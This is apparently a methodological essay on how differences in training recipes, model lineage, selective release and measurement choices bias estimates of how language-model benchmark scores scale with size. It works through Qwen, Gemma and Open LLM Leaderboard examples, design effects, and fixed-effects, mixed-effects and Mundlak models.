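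Among these follow-ups, 79 per cent of those at 3 billion parameters descend from an Alibaba model, while 90 per cent of those at 7 or 8 billion descend from a Meta model. Comparing the two sizes therefore largely means comparing the two developers. In the Qwen Team's tests of base models, Llama-3-8B scores 35.4 on MMLU-Pro, against 34.6 for Qwen2.5-3B, and is 22 points behind the smaller model on a mathematics test. An analyst who pooled the descendants of these two models could easily conclude that size hardly matters, even though moving from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-7B raises the MMLU-Pro score by 10.4 points.

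The leaderboard entries come from relatively few separate pretraining runs. Vake and colleagues found that over 300 models on the first leaderboard named a model from the French developer Mistral as their base, and over 200 named Llama 3. These are probably undercounts, because uploaders do not have to name a base model. For the second version, Hardy and colleagues sorted the models into 54 broad families, with an average of 79 models each. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 leaderboard entries to 211 base models and assigned each derivative the token count of its base.

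Thousands of entries can contain much less information about size than their number suggests. The 287 follow-ups of Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct share one pretraining run, and nearly all started at the same size. They can show how much tuning changes a score, but they provide little evidence of how a larger model from Meta would have scored. A regression that treats them as independent gives that one run too much weight and makes the slope look more precise than it is. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication.

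Merging makes a model's descent harder to trace. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) describes two merged models, each with 7 billion parameters, prepared for the first leaderboard. The first, supermario_v1, combines NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus, both descended from Beagle14-7B. The merge discards a random 30 per cent of the changes that tuning made to each parent and combines the rest. The second, supermario_v2, combines WildMarcoroni-Variant1-7B and WestSeverus-7B-DPO-v2, both descended from Mistral-7B-v0.1. It therefore builds on Mistral's pretraining, but "Mistral" does not appear in its name or in either parent's name.

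The account that uploaded a model is a poor guide to its pretraining for the same reason. The 714 accounts on the second leaderboard had submitted an average of 6 models each. Vake and colleagues found 1,829 accounts on the first leaderboard, and the 200 most active had submitted about half the models. Grouping models by account splits one pretraining recipe across hundreds of groups when hundreds of people tune the same Llama model, and it combines several recipes in one group when one person tunes models from several developers.

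DeepSeek has published models of the second kind. It used its R1 model as a teacher for two existing models, one from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters and one from Meta with 70 billion. The Qwen Team reports that the larger model scores lower on a mathematics contest (70.0 against 72.6), the same on a coding test, and higher on difficult science questions (65.2 against 62.1). Although both models come from one account and had the same teacher, their scores reflect differences in Meta's and Alibaba's pretraining as well as in size.

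### The direction of each mechanism

In the table, mechanisms that give larger models a better recipe make the slope too steep, and those that give them a worse recipe make it too flat. For tokens, the target is the effect of model size with the amount of training data held fixed.

| Mechanism | Documented case | Recipe of larger models | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and data mixture | Gemma 3 had 2 trillion tokens at 1 billion parameters and 14 trillion at 27 billion; every Qwen3 model had 36 trillion | Better in Gemma 3, much the same in Qwen3 | Token counts inside and between families; mixtures mainly between them |
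| Distillation and pruning | The smaller Gemma 2 models learned from a large teacher; Nvidia pruned a larger model to make Minitron 4B | Worse | Inside families |
| Budget | The Qwen Team labelled over 30 trillion tokens to choose its data | Usually better | Between developers |
| Post-training | Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters learned from flagships that had four stages of training | Worse in Qwen3, possibly better elsewhere | Inside families |
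| Release date | Qwen3-14B outscores Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU-Pro | Worse if the largest models are old, better if they are new | Mostly between families, but inside them when a developer updates one size |
| Deployment choices and community tuning | The best derivatives have their largest advantage below 10 billion parameters | Worse among the best models, uncertain on average | Inside and between families |

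## How confounding changes the estimated slope

A short formula gives the size of the error in a slope when recipe quality rises or falls with model size.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose that a single number Q measures the quality of a model's recipe, and that

score = a + b × log10(N) + g × Q + e

Here b is the slope the analyst wants, g is the number of points that one unit of recipe quality adds at a fixed size, and e covers everything unrelated to size and recipe. Across the models in the dataset, recipe quality has its own least-squares line against size:

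Q = h + k × log10(N) + u

The slope k is positive if the larger models tend to have better recipes. The remainder u has no correlation with size, because least squares removes any. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

score = (a + g × h) + (b + g × k) × log10(N) + (g × u + e)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with log size, so regressing the score on log size alone gives a slope of b + g × k. The bias is g × k, the effect of recipe quality on the score multiplied by the slope of recipe quality on log size.

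The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls this result Cochran's formula and proves it using linear algebra. If b and g are the coefficients from a regression that includes Q, the formula holds exactly in any dataset, even if the true relationship is not a straight line. But g × k is a bias only if the regression that includes Q gives the right answer. If size causes the difference in recipe, g × k may be part of the effect the analyst wants to estimate.

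The bias disappears if the recipe has no effect on scores or is uncorrelated with model size. For example, a recipe that adds 12 points to models of every size raises the fitted line without changing its slope, as long as the recipe is equally common at every size.

With several omitted features, the bias is the sum of one such product for each. Adjusting for only some of them can make the estimate worse. Suppose extra training text adds 6 points to the slope and distillation of the small models subtracts 6. The two errors cancel, so the pooled slope is correct. If an analyst then adjusts for token counts alone, the estimate becomes 6 points too low, assuming the two features are otherwise unrelated. Collecting more models of the same kind does not remove the bias, since neither g nor k shrinks as the dataset grows.

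### A toy case

Suppose the true slope is 15 points per tenfold increase in size and a new recipe is worth 12 points at any size. The six possible models then have these scores:

| | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| New recipe | 42 | 57 | 72 |

With all six models, recipe and size are unrelated and the pooled slope is 15. But suppose the family with the old recipe has models of 1 and 10 billion parameters, and the one with the new recipe has models of 10 and 100 billion. The analyst sees scores of 30, 45, 57 and 72. The average log size is that of a 10-billion-parameter model and the average score is 51. The smallest model is one unit of log size below the average and 21 points below the average score, and the largest is one unit and 21 points above. The two middle models have exactly the average size, so they do not affect the slope,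 which is

(1 × 21 + 1 × 21) / (1 + 1) = 21

The formula gives the same answer. If Q is 0 for the old recipe and 1 for the new one, it rises by 0.5 per tenfold increase in size, so the bias is 12 × 0.5 = 6 points.

The bias is negative if the family with the new recipe is the smaller one. For example, if old models with 10 and 100 billion parameters score 45 and 60, and new ones with 1 and 10 billion score 42 and 57, the smallest and largest models differ by 18 points over a hundredfold increase in size. The pooled slope is therefore 9 points per tenfold increase, compared with 15 within each family, and the bias is 12 × −0.5 = −6 points. If the new recipe were worth 40 points instead of 12, the pooled slope would be −5, although a larger model would still beat a smaller one with the same recipe.

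Comparing models only with others in their own family gives a slope of 15 in both cases. An analyst cannot tell from the pooled scores alone whether 21 is too high or 9 is too low, because that depends on which family has the better recipe. Real recipes can improve or worsen with size, so the analyst does not know the sign of the bias in advance.

### The same calculation with real scores

*Qwen3 Technical Report* makes it possible to repeat this exercise, because the Qwen Team ran base models from several families through one test procedure. These are the MMLU-Pro scores for the three families with several dense models:

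| Family | Parameters (billions) | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 15.7, 28.5, 34.6, 45.0, 51.2, 55.1, 58.1 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 24.7, 36.8, 50.6, 56.7, 61.0, 65.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 9.7, 29.2, 44.9, 52.9 |

A family's slope is a ratio. The numerator is the sum, over the family's models, of each model's difference from the family's average log size times its difference from the family's average score. The denominator is the sum of the squared differences in log size. The common within-family slope is the total of the three families' numerators divided by the total of their denominators. The pooled slope is the same ratio calculated with differences from the averages of all 17 models.

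| | Sum of products | Sum of squares | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 69.38 | 3.441 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 | 48.22 | 1.968 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.35 | 1.154 | 30.6 |
| Within families, combined | 152.95 | 6.563 | 23.3 |
| Pooled | 149.18 | 6.612 | 22.6 |

The pooled and within-family slopes differ by only 0.7 points, even though the recipes differ a great deal. Qwen3 leads the other Qwen generation by 9.9 points at 14 billion parameters and by 10.4 points at 32 billion, the two sizes at which both have a model. The slopes are close because all three families cover a similar range of sizes, and over 99 per cent of the variation in log size is within families. In the formula, g is large and k is close to zero.

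The estimated slope can change a lot depending on which sizes a dataset includes from each family. The next table uses only the two Qwen generations, with Qwen3 treated as the better recipe.

| Models included | Within-family slope | Recipe effect, g | Recipe slope, k | Bias, g × k | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 21.7 | 10.7 | −0.07 | −0.8 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 up to 7 billion, Qwen3 from 8 billion | 23.0 | 9.8 | 0.68 | 6.6 | 29.6 |
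| Qwen3 up to 8 billion, Qwen2.5 from 14 billion | 24.2 | 14.6 | −0.62 | −9.0 | 15.2 |

Small discrepancies are due to rounding. The two selections of seven models share a developer, benchmark and test procedure, but their pooled slopes differ by a factor of almost two. Their within-family slopes are much closer, at 23.0 and 24.2.

In the last row, the regression estimates the value of the Qwen3 recipe at 14.6 points, well above the roughly 10 points that direct comparisons give. The estimate is too high because the regression fits a straight line, while scores level off among the larger models. All the larger models in that selection are Qwen2.5, so the regression attributes part of the levelling off to a worse recipe.

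Any of the within-family slopes may differ from the true effect of size, because recipes also vary within families. For example, the Gemma 3 models were trained on different numbers of tokens.

### Selective release

Analysts see only the models that developers publish, not all the models they train. Suppose developers train three models at each size with the same recipe, and by chance one scores 6 points below the expected score, one matches it and one scores 6 points above. With the old recipe from the toy case, the scores are 24, 30 and 36 at 1 billion parameters, 39, 45 and 51 at 10 billion, and 54, 60 and 66 at 100 billion.

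If developers release only models that score above 35, two of the smallest models drop out and seven models remain. The slope falls from 15 to 12.75 because the only small model left scored high for its size by luck.

If the standard instead depends on size, and developers release only the best of the three models at each size, the released models score 36, 51 and 66. The slope is still 15, but the line is 6 points too high. A forecaster would then overestimate the score of a typical new model, though not of one that had passed the same selection.

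The slope changes when selection is stricter at one end of the size range. Small models are cheap to train, so a developer can make many and publish the best, but a developer who has paid for one very large model may publish it however well it performs. This flattens the line. If researchers instead publish all their small experimental models while companies hold back disappointing large ones, the line becomes too steep. In the example, releasing every model at 1 and 10 billion parameters but only the best at 100 billion gives a slope of 17.25.

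Adjusting for family does not solve this problem, because lucky models may be over-represented at the same sizes in every family. It is also unclear how strong the selection is. Google released Gemma 3 1B even though its base version scores 9.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, slightly below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so developers do not apply a strict minimum score to every release. The Open LLM Leaderboard also accepted weak models. Selection is probably more severe in charts that show only the best model at each size.

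### Wrong parameter counts

Random errors in recorded size pull the slope towards zero. If the errors are unrelated to the true sizes and the scores, the regression estimates

true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true log sizes and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose the recorded counts are typically off by about 12 per cent, which is a standard deviation of 0.05 in log10 units. In a dataset where log size has a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope shrinks by only 1 per cent. Among models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, the standard deviation of log size is also about 0.05, and the same errors halve the slope. Rounded model names are therefore harmless in a dataset running from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but not in a comparison of models that are nearly the same size.

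Systematic errors in recorded parameter counts can matter more than random ones. Quantisation is one possible source, because a file can pack eight 4-bit parameters into one 32-bit number. Software that counts stored numbers would then record a 70-billion-parameter model as having 8.75 billion. Its high score would appear among those of smaller models and flatten the fitted line. Hardy and colleagues dropped entries without a positive parameter count, but this removes only impossible values, so this error would remain.

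Studies also define model size differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, while Liu and colleagues include them. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 tokens, so a model that stores 1,024 numbers for each uses 155 million parameters on the vocabulary, about a quarter of the total in a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The share is usually much smaller in large models, so including these parameters makes the smallest models look closer in size to the largest, which steepens the slope.

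When a fit includes mixture-of-experts models, the estimated slope depends on whether size means total or active parameters. Qwen3 has one such model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, which scores 61.5 on MMLU-Pro, and another with 235 billion total and 22 billion active, which scores 68.2. The six dense Qwen3 models alone give a slope of 24.5 points. Adding the two mixture-of-experts models lowers the slope to 23.3 if size is measured by active parameters and to 17.3 if it is measured by total parameters. Part of the drop to 17.3 occurs because scores level off at large sizes, and the 235-billion-parameter model is far larger than all the others by total count.

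### Floors and ceilings

Percentage scores do not capture every improvement. On GPQA, where guessing earns 25 per cent, the Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters score 24.7, 24.2 and 26.3, and the 32-billion-parameter model scores 48.0. A line fitted to the three small models would suggest that size has almost no effect on this test, while a line from the 3-billion to the 32-billion model rises 21 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The small models may well have improved with size without getting more answers right.

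Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, approach the opposite limit, 100 per cent. Qwen3's score rises from 59.6 at 0.6 billion parameters to 87.8 at 4 billion, a slope of 34 points per tenfold increase in size. From 4 billion to 32 billion it rises only to 93.4, a slope of 6. Converting the scores to log-odds reduces the problem by stretching the scale near 100 per cent, but the slopes still differ, at 1.9 and 0.7.

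A benchmark's score ceiling can also make a better recipe appear to weaken the effect of size. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen3 model beats the smallest Qwen2.5 model by 18 points, but at 32 billion parameters the lead is 0.5 points because Qwen2.5 already scores 92.9. Between the smallest model and the 32-billion-parameter one, Qwen3's slope is 31 per cent lower than Qwen2.5's in percentage points and 19 per cent lower in log-odds, so some of the apparent difference in scaling comes from the choice of units.

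The Open LLM Leaderboard's rescaling adds another distortion because it sets every score below the random-guessing rate to 0. This raises the scores of weak models that guess unluckily without lowering the scores of those that guess luckily, so the average for the weakest models ends up above 0. If those models are mostly small, the slope becomes slightly flatter.

For some multiple-choice tests on which small models do poorly, Liu and colleagues replace accuracy with the Brier score. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a model gives each answer and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for each wrong one, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75. A somewhat better model might give the right answer 0.35 and the others 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10, for a score of 0.615. It still picks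 the wrong answer, so its accuracy on that question is zero even though its Brier score is better. Calculating the Brier score requires the models' probabilities, which a table of percentages does not include.

### False precision from related submissions

The distortions so far move the slope. Pseudo-replication, the treatment of related submissions as independent, makes it look more certain than it is.

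Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all observations were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation for an average:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. With the leaderboard's average of 6 entries per account and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3.5. The 4,281 entries then carry about as much information about the average score as 1,220 independent ones, and the correct standard error is 1.9 times the naive one.

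The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but it seems plausible. Hardy and colleagues estimate how much scores vary with contributor, architecture and other factors. A rough calculation from their figures gives a correlation of about 0.3 between the average scores of two models that share only a contributor, and 0.55 if they also share an architecture.

More submissions from the same accounts can add only a limited amount of information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective size of one group cannot exceed 1/ρ. In its experiments, language models judged the same items ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At a ρ of 0.5, an account with 6 entries counts as 1.7 independent entries, and an account with 100 counts as 1.98.

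The average group size also understates the design effect when some accounts submit far more models than others. The calculation should use the size of the group that the average entry belongs to. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a collection of 946 documents that average 14.84 sentences, but the average sentence belongs to a document with 26.37. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 200 of the 1,829 accounts had submitted about half the models, so the average model's group was at least 2.6 times the plain average. If the second version were as uneven, its design effect would be at least 8.2, leaving about 520 effective entries.

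These figures are for an average score. For a slope, it also matters how model sizes are distributed within accounts. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people, gave four models the same 120 prompts five times each. The 2,400 answers were worth only 407 independent ones for comparing prompts, but the grouping by prompt made comparisons between models more precise, because every model had answered every prompt. Applying the design effect to the model comparisons would have increased their standard errors when they should have been reduced.

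The same is true of size. For groups of equal size, a standard approximation for a slope is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ × ρ_size

where ρ now refers to what is left of the scores after fitting the line, and ρ_size is the correlation between the log sizes of two models from the same account. With m = 6 and ρ = 0.5, it gives the following.

| Sizes uploaded by each account | ρ_size | Design effect | Effective entries |
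|---|---|---|---|
| One size only | 1 | 3.5 | 1,220 |
| Somewhat similar sizes | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1,900 |
| Sizes unrelated to account | 0 | 1 | 4,280 |
| The same full range in every account | −0.2 | 0.5 | 8,560 |

In the last row, anything that raises or lowers all of one account's scores cancels out when the analyst compares that account's large and small models. Real accounts are probably nearer the top of the table, since people often tune several versions of one base model. The loss can be much larger when entries are grouped by base model instead of by account. At a ρ of 0.5, the 287 follow-ups of Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are nearly all the same size, would count as about two independent entries.

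An analyst can avoid guessing these correlations by using clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for test questions that come in related groups. The method multiplies the deviations of each pair of observations in a group and adds the products to the variance. The products roughly cancel when the deviations are unrelated, so the standard error barely changes, but when the deviations are identical, each group counts as one observation. For regression, the method also uses each model's distance from the average log size, so it accounts for how the sizes are arranged.

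Clustering changes the uncertainty around a slope but not the slope itself. In the toy case, it would widen the interval around 21 but leave the 6-point bias. Removing the bias requires information about the recipe, and a small dataset may contain too little of it. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* includes recipe and log size in a regression on 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters. The outcome is the logarithm of the number of items at which a model's recall has fallen halfway. The coefficient on log size is 0.82, with a family-clustered interval from 0.70 to 1.21, and the coefficient for a modern recipe is 0.12, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.36. Only three of the models have a modern recipe, all with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the study treats the lack of a clear recipe effect as weak evidence. The 11 models come from only four families, and clustered intervals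 are unreliable with so few groups.

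## Fixed effects and mixed-effects models

In the toy case, the pooled slope was 21 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 15 within each family, because the family with the better recipe also had the larger models. An analyst who knows each model's family can use that information in several ways, some of which remove much less of the error than others.

### One intercept per family

A fixed-effects regression gives every family its own intercept:

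score_ij = a_j + b × x_ij + e_ij

Here x_ij is the log10 size of model i in family j. The intercept a_j absorbs anything that raises or lowers all of a family's scores by the same amount, such as a better data mixture. Subtracting each family's averages from both sides removes the intercepts and leaves the slope alone:

score_ij − (average score)_j = b × (x_ij − (average x)_j) + (e_ij − (average e)_j)

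In the toy case, the smaller model in each family is 0.5 units of log size below the family's average size and 7.5 points below its average score. The larger model is above both averages by the same amounts. The estimated slope is therefore 7.5 / 0.5 = 15, which is the correct value.

Economists faced the same problem when studying farms. Bellemare and Millimet (2025) describe in *Retrospectives* how the economist Yair Mundlak came to use fixed effects in a 1961 article on agricultural productivity, a subject in which researchers thought "management bias" had distorted the results. Heckman (2021) explains in *Panel Data Analysis* that a farm's output depends on its manager's ability, which the data do not record and which is correlated with the inputs the farm uses. If better managers use more inputs, a regression across farms overstates the effect of the inputs because it includes some of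 the effect of the managers' skill. Comparing each farm with itself in other years solves this, provided the manager's ability stays the same.

Developers change their training recipes over time, so the choice of group matters. Suppose one company released both toy families. An intercept for each developer would give all four models the same intercept, and the slope would return to 21. Similarly, a single Alibaba intercept would not remove the 10-point gap between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Adding an intercept for each release period helps if the two generations fall in different periods, but family intercepts separate them either way.

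Fixed effects also discard a lot of data. A family with models of only one size has no size differences to compare, so it contributes nothing to b. Bell and Jones (2015), in *Explaining Fixed Effects*, discuss this problem in research on whether democracy prevents war. Most countries in the data never change their regime, or never move between peace and war, so fixed effects effectively drop them from the sample. Grouping leaderboard entries by base model effectively drops most of the 287 follow-ups of Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the same way, and may leave surprisingly few informative models out of several thousand.

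Fixed-effects models also cannot estimate the effect of anything that is constant within a family. Bell and Jones quote a textbook example about the effect of schooling on wages. A standard test indicated that the analyst should use fixed effects, but this method could not estimate the effect of schooling because each person's schooling was constant throughout the data. The same problem arises in estimating the effect of a particular data mixture if every model in a family was trained on it.

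Recipes also differ within families, which is the more serious limitation when estimating the effect of size. Suppose the developer of the older toy family distils its 1-billion-parameter model from a larger teacher, which adds 4 points to that model only. The family's scores are now 34 and 45 instead of 30 and 45, so its slope falls from 15 to 11. The other family's slope is still 15, so the fixed-effects estimate for the two together is 13. The family intercept cannot absorb the 4 points because they do not apply to both models.

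### Random intercepts

A mixed-effects model treats the family intercepts as draws from a distribution:

score_ij = a + b × x_ij + u_j + e_ij

The family effect u_j has a mean of zero and a variance of σ_u², and the remaining scatter e_ij has a variance of σ_e². The regression estimates these two variances instead of a separate free intercept for every family, which greatly reduces the number of parameters when there are hundreds of families. Families with only one model still contribute to the estimates. The standard errors also account for the similarity between models in the same family.

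A random intercept model assumes that u_j is unrelated to model size. But u_j is the quality of a family's recipe, and the analyst adjusted for family because recipe quality may be correlated with model size. If it is, the random intercept removes only part of the confounding between families, and how much it removes depends on variances that are unrelated to the strength of the confounding.

The toy case shows how this happens. The average log sizes of the two families differ by 1, and their average scores are 37.5 and 64.5, so the slope between the family averages is 27. That slope combines the true effect of 15 with the 12 points that the new recipe is worth. The random-intercept estimate is a weighted average of the slope within families and the slope between them:

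slope = (15 + 27w) / (1 + w), where w = σ_e² / (σ_e² + 2σ_u²)

The 2 is the number of models in each family. Two intercepts 12 points apart have a sample variance of 72. With σ_u² set to 72, the estimate depends on how widely models scatter around their family's line.

| Typical scatter around the family line | w | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.03 | 15.3 |
| 6.9 points | 0.25 | 17.4 |
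| 12 points | 0.50 | 19.0 |

If there is no family variance, w is 1 and the estimate equals the pooled slope of 21. As the family variance grows, w falls toward 0 and the estimate approaches the fixed-effects slope of 15.

When models scatter widely, the regression cannot separate the effect of a better recipe from luck in a family's high scores, so it gives more weight to comparisons between families. More models per family would reduce w. A narrow range of sizes within each family has the opposite effect. If the two models in each toy family differed only twofold in size, while the family averages stayed a factor of ten apart, the estimate at w = 0.25 would be 23.8 instead of 17.4.

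Estimates from real base models can be much better than this. One selection from the Qwen Team's tests combined Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters with Qwen3 models of 8 billion or more, which gave a within-family slope of 23.0 on MMLU-Pro and a pooled slope of 29.6. A random-intercept model fitted to the same seven scores by restricted maximum likelihood, the usual method, gives a slope of about 23.4. The scores lie close to their family lines, and the estimated family variance is about ten times the residual variance, so comparisons between families get very little weight. With all 17 models from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the choice of w hardly matters because the pooled and within-family slopes are close.

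Public leaderboards are harder to analyse because two of their features push a random-intercept estimate back towards the pooled slope. Community fine-tunes of one base model can differ by many points at the same size, which raises the residual variance, and many groups cover only a narrow range of sizes.

### Adding each family's average size

The remedy takes one extra term. Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*, proposed including each group's average of the explanatory variable, which here is the family's mean log size:

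score_ij = a + b × x_ij + d × (average x)_j + u_j + e_ij

The new term accounts for any tendency of families with larger models to have better or worse recipes, so the random intercept covers only the remaining differences in quality. In the toy case, b is 15 and d is 12, whatever the variances are. The estimate of b is the same as the fixed-effects estimate, and Bell and Jones quote Mundlak's conclusion that "there is only one estimator".

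Bell and Jones prefer to write the same model in a form that shows the two slopes separately:

score_ij = a + b_W × (x_ij − (average x)_j) + b_B × (average x)_j + u_j + e_ij

They call this the within-between model. In the toy case, the within slope b_W is 15 and the between slope b_B is 27, and d is their difference. A random-intercept model without the extra term forces the two slopes to be equal. If the slopes differ, Bell and Jones say, the model's single coefficient is an uninterpretable weighted average of two different processes.

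They argue that there are "few, if any, occasions" on which fixed effects are the better choice, because the within-between model gives the same within slope and can also include variables that are constant in a group. According to Bellemare and Millimet, applied economists have mostly preferred fixed effects. An analyst who only wants the within-family slope can use either model. The within-between model is more useful when the question is also about features of whole families, or when slopes differ between families.

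The coefficient d can also be used to test for confounding. A blog post by Stata, the maker of a statistics package, describes how to add the group averages and check whether their coefficients are zero. With few families the test is weak, so a statistically insignificant result is poor evidence that family quality and size are unrelated.

The between slope is not a second estimate of the effect of size. Among the 17 base models, Qwen3 has a geometric mean size of 4.9 billion parameters and an average MMLU-Pro score of 49.2, compared with 6.0 billion and 34.2 for Gemma 3 and 6.5 billion and 41.2 for Qwen2.5. With each family weighted by its number of models, the line fitted to these averages falls by about 78 points per tenfold increase in size. The slope is negative because Qwen3 happens to have both the best recipe and the smallest average size, and it is so steep because the families differ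 little in average size. Bell and Jones warn that omitted variables can still bias group-level effects and that their model is no panacea.

The extra term also does not correct for recipe differences inside a family. In the distillation example, the within slope is 13 in all three models: fixed effects, Mundlak's version and the within-between model.

Many studies adjust for both developer and release period. Baltagi (2023) shows that Mundlak's equivalence extends to two sets of groups when the regression includes the averages for both. Baltagi and Liu (2026) find in *The Mundlak Estimator in a Panel Data Model* that the equivalence can fail if the residuals are correlated over time. They could easily be correlated for a developer whose successive models share improvements that nobody outside the company has recorded.

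### Developer and period effects in 809 models

The largest published application of fixed effects to this question is the study by Mertens and colleagues of 809 models. They start from the MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, and convert it to log-odds. Their regression is

log-odds_i = a + b × log10(C_i) + (period effect) + (developer effect) + e_i

where C_i is the model's training compute. There are three release periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. They also ran the regression on major developers alone, and then on the halves of that group below and above the median compute.

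| Sample | Models | Slope per tenfold compute | Standard error | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.192 | 2.2 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.142 | 2.4 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 0.240 | 3.0 |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 0.116 | 1.6 |

The main estimate is fairly imprecise, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 1.17. The slope for the larger models is less than half the slope for the smaller ones. The outcome is already in log-odds, so scores approaching the 100 per cent ceiling do not obviously explain the difference. Returns to compute may diminish on this benchmark, but errors in the compute figures could also flatten the slope. Those errors are probably worst among the larger models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appear only in that half and do not publish the information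 needed to calculate compute.

The developer effects also adjust only partly for differences between developers. Ten companies or model groups get their own intercepts: DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, 01-AI and Nvidia. The other 687 models, or 85 per cent of the sample, share three intercepts, for developers classed as small, medium or large by their models' average compute. Two unrelated developers in the same class get the same intercept even if one has a much better recipe, so the main slope still relies heavily on comparisons between developers. Mertens and colleagues report similar results when they give IBM, Mistral or Tencent its own intercept, but most of the small developers remain grouped together.

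**Compute multipliers.** A developer effect in log-odds is hard to picture, so Mertens and colleagues convert it into the amount of compute that would have the same effect. Multiplying a model's compute by M raises the log-odds by b × log10(M). Setting this equal to an effect δ and solving for M gives

M = 10^(δ / b)

The effect for the last period, relative to the first, is 0.692. Dividing by the slope, 0.789, gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5. By this estimate, a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last. The same formula gives multipliers of 2.3 for DeepSeek, 60.5 for Microsoft and about 61 for Nvidia, relative to small developers. Because the slope is in the denominator of the exponent, any error in it changes every multiplier.

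The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so a factor of 7.5 amounts to roughly 3.5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, collects three other estimates, which work out to between about 3 and 4 a year. The agreement is less impressive when the middle period is included. Its effect is 0.702, or a multiplier of 7.8, so all the shared progress seems to have happened between the first and second periods. A change in the kinds of models people submitted could produce this pattern, but steady improvement in methods would not. For major developers alone, the effect for the last period is only 0.307, with a standard error of 0.230, and the multiplier is 2.2.

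Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis with an effect for each quarter, and again with a smooth trend in months, to check whether their broad periods distorted the results. The developer multipliers and variance shares hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the developer effects merely reflect release dates. Developers with the same intercept may still have had recipes of different quality.

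Some of what they call a company's "secret sauce" may be compute missing from the data, as with Nvidia's pruned Minitron 4B. Any pruned model looks very efficient in the regression, which raises its developer's multiplier.

The third multiplier measures differences between individual models. Mertens and colleagues adjusted for compute, period and developer, then compared the residuals of the major developers' models. A model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, a gap of about 1.27 in log-odds. On MATH Level 5 the factor is 186. These residuals include the effects of tuning, specialisation, measurement error and changes in a developer's methods over time, because a developer intercept doesn't remove them.

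This variation biases the slope if the efficient models tend to be small. Mertens and colleagues tested for a similar pattern among developers by regressing each one's multiplier on the average compute of its models, relative to others of the same period. Developers whose models averaged ten times the compute had multipliers that were lower by 6.6, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Using a random intercept for developers would have required assuming no such relationship, so fixed effects were the safer choice for the ten companies.

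Using a single multiplier for each period also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Mertens and colleagues tested this by letting the slope change over time. The slope was 0.642 in the first period, 0.128 higher in the second (standard error 0.169) and 0.160 higher in the third (standard error 0.193). Neither increase was statistically significant, but with standard errors this large, the test could have missed a real change. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, by contrast, describes experiments in which most of the efficiency gains of the past decade came from innovations whose benefits grow with compute. If so, 7.5 is an average over runs of different sizes and could be too low for the largest.

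Mertens and colleagues also use a Shapley decomposition to divide up the variation in scores. This method adds the predictors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the share of variation explained. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32 per cent of the variation, and 47 per cent remains unexplained. Among major developers, compute's share rises to 45 per cent. Depending on the sample, developer effects account for 14 to 34 per cent and shared progress for 3 to 10 per cent.

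These shares do not show how much of the apparent effect of compute is due to recipes. If skilled developers also have the most compute, some of the variation could be attributed to either compute or recipes, and the decomposition splits it by averaging over the orders in which the factors are added to the model. The shares also depend on the sample. If compute varies enormously across the sample, it will get a large share even if its slope is modest.

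Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance. They compare the top model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Their normalised scores are 30.2 and 84.6 per cent, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. The regression attributes +2.9 of this difference to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the developer and −1.3 to the individual model. Compute alone therefore more than accounts for the improvement, and GPT-4.5 is estimated to be rather inefficient for an OpenAI model.

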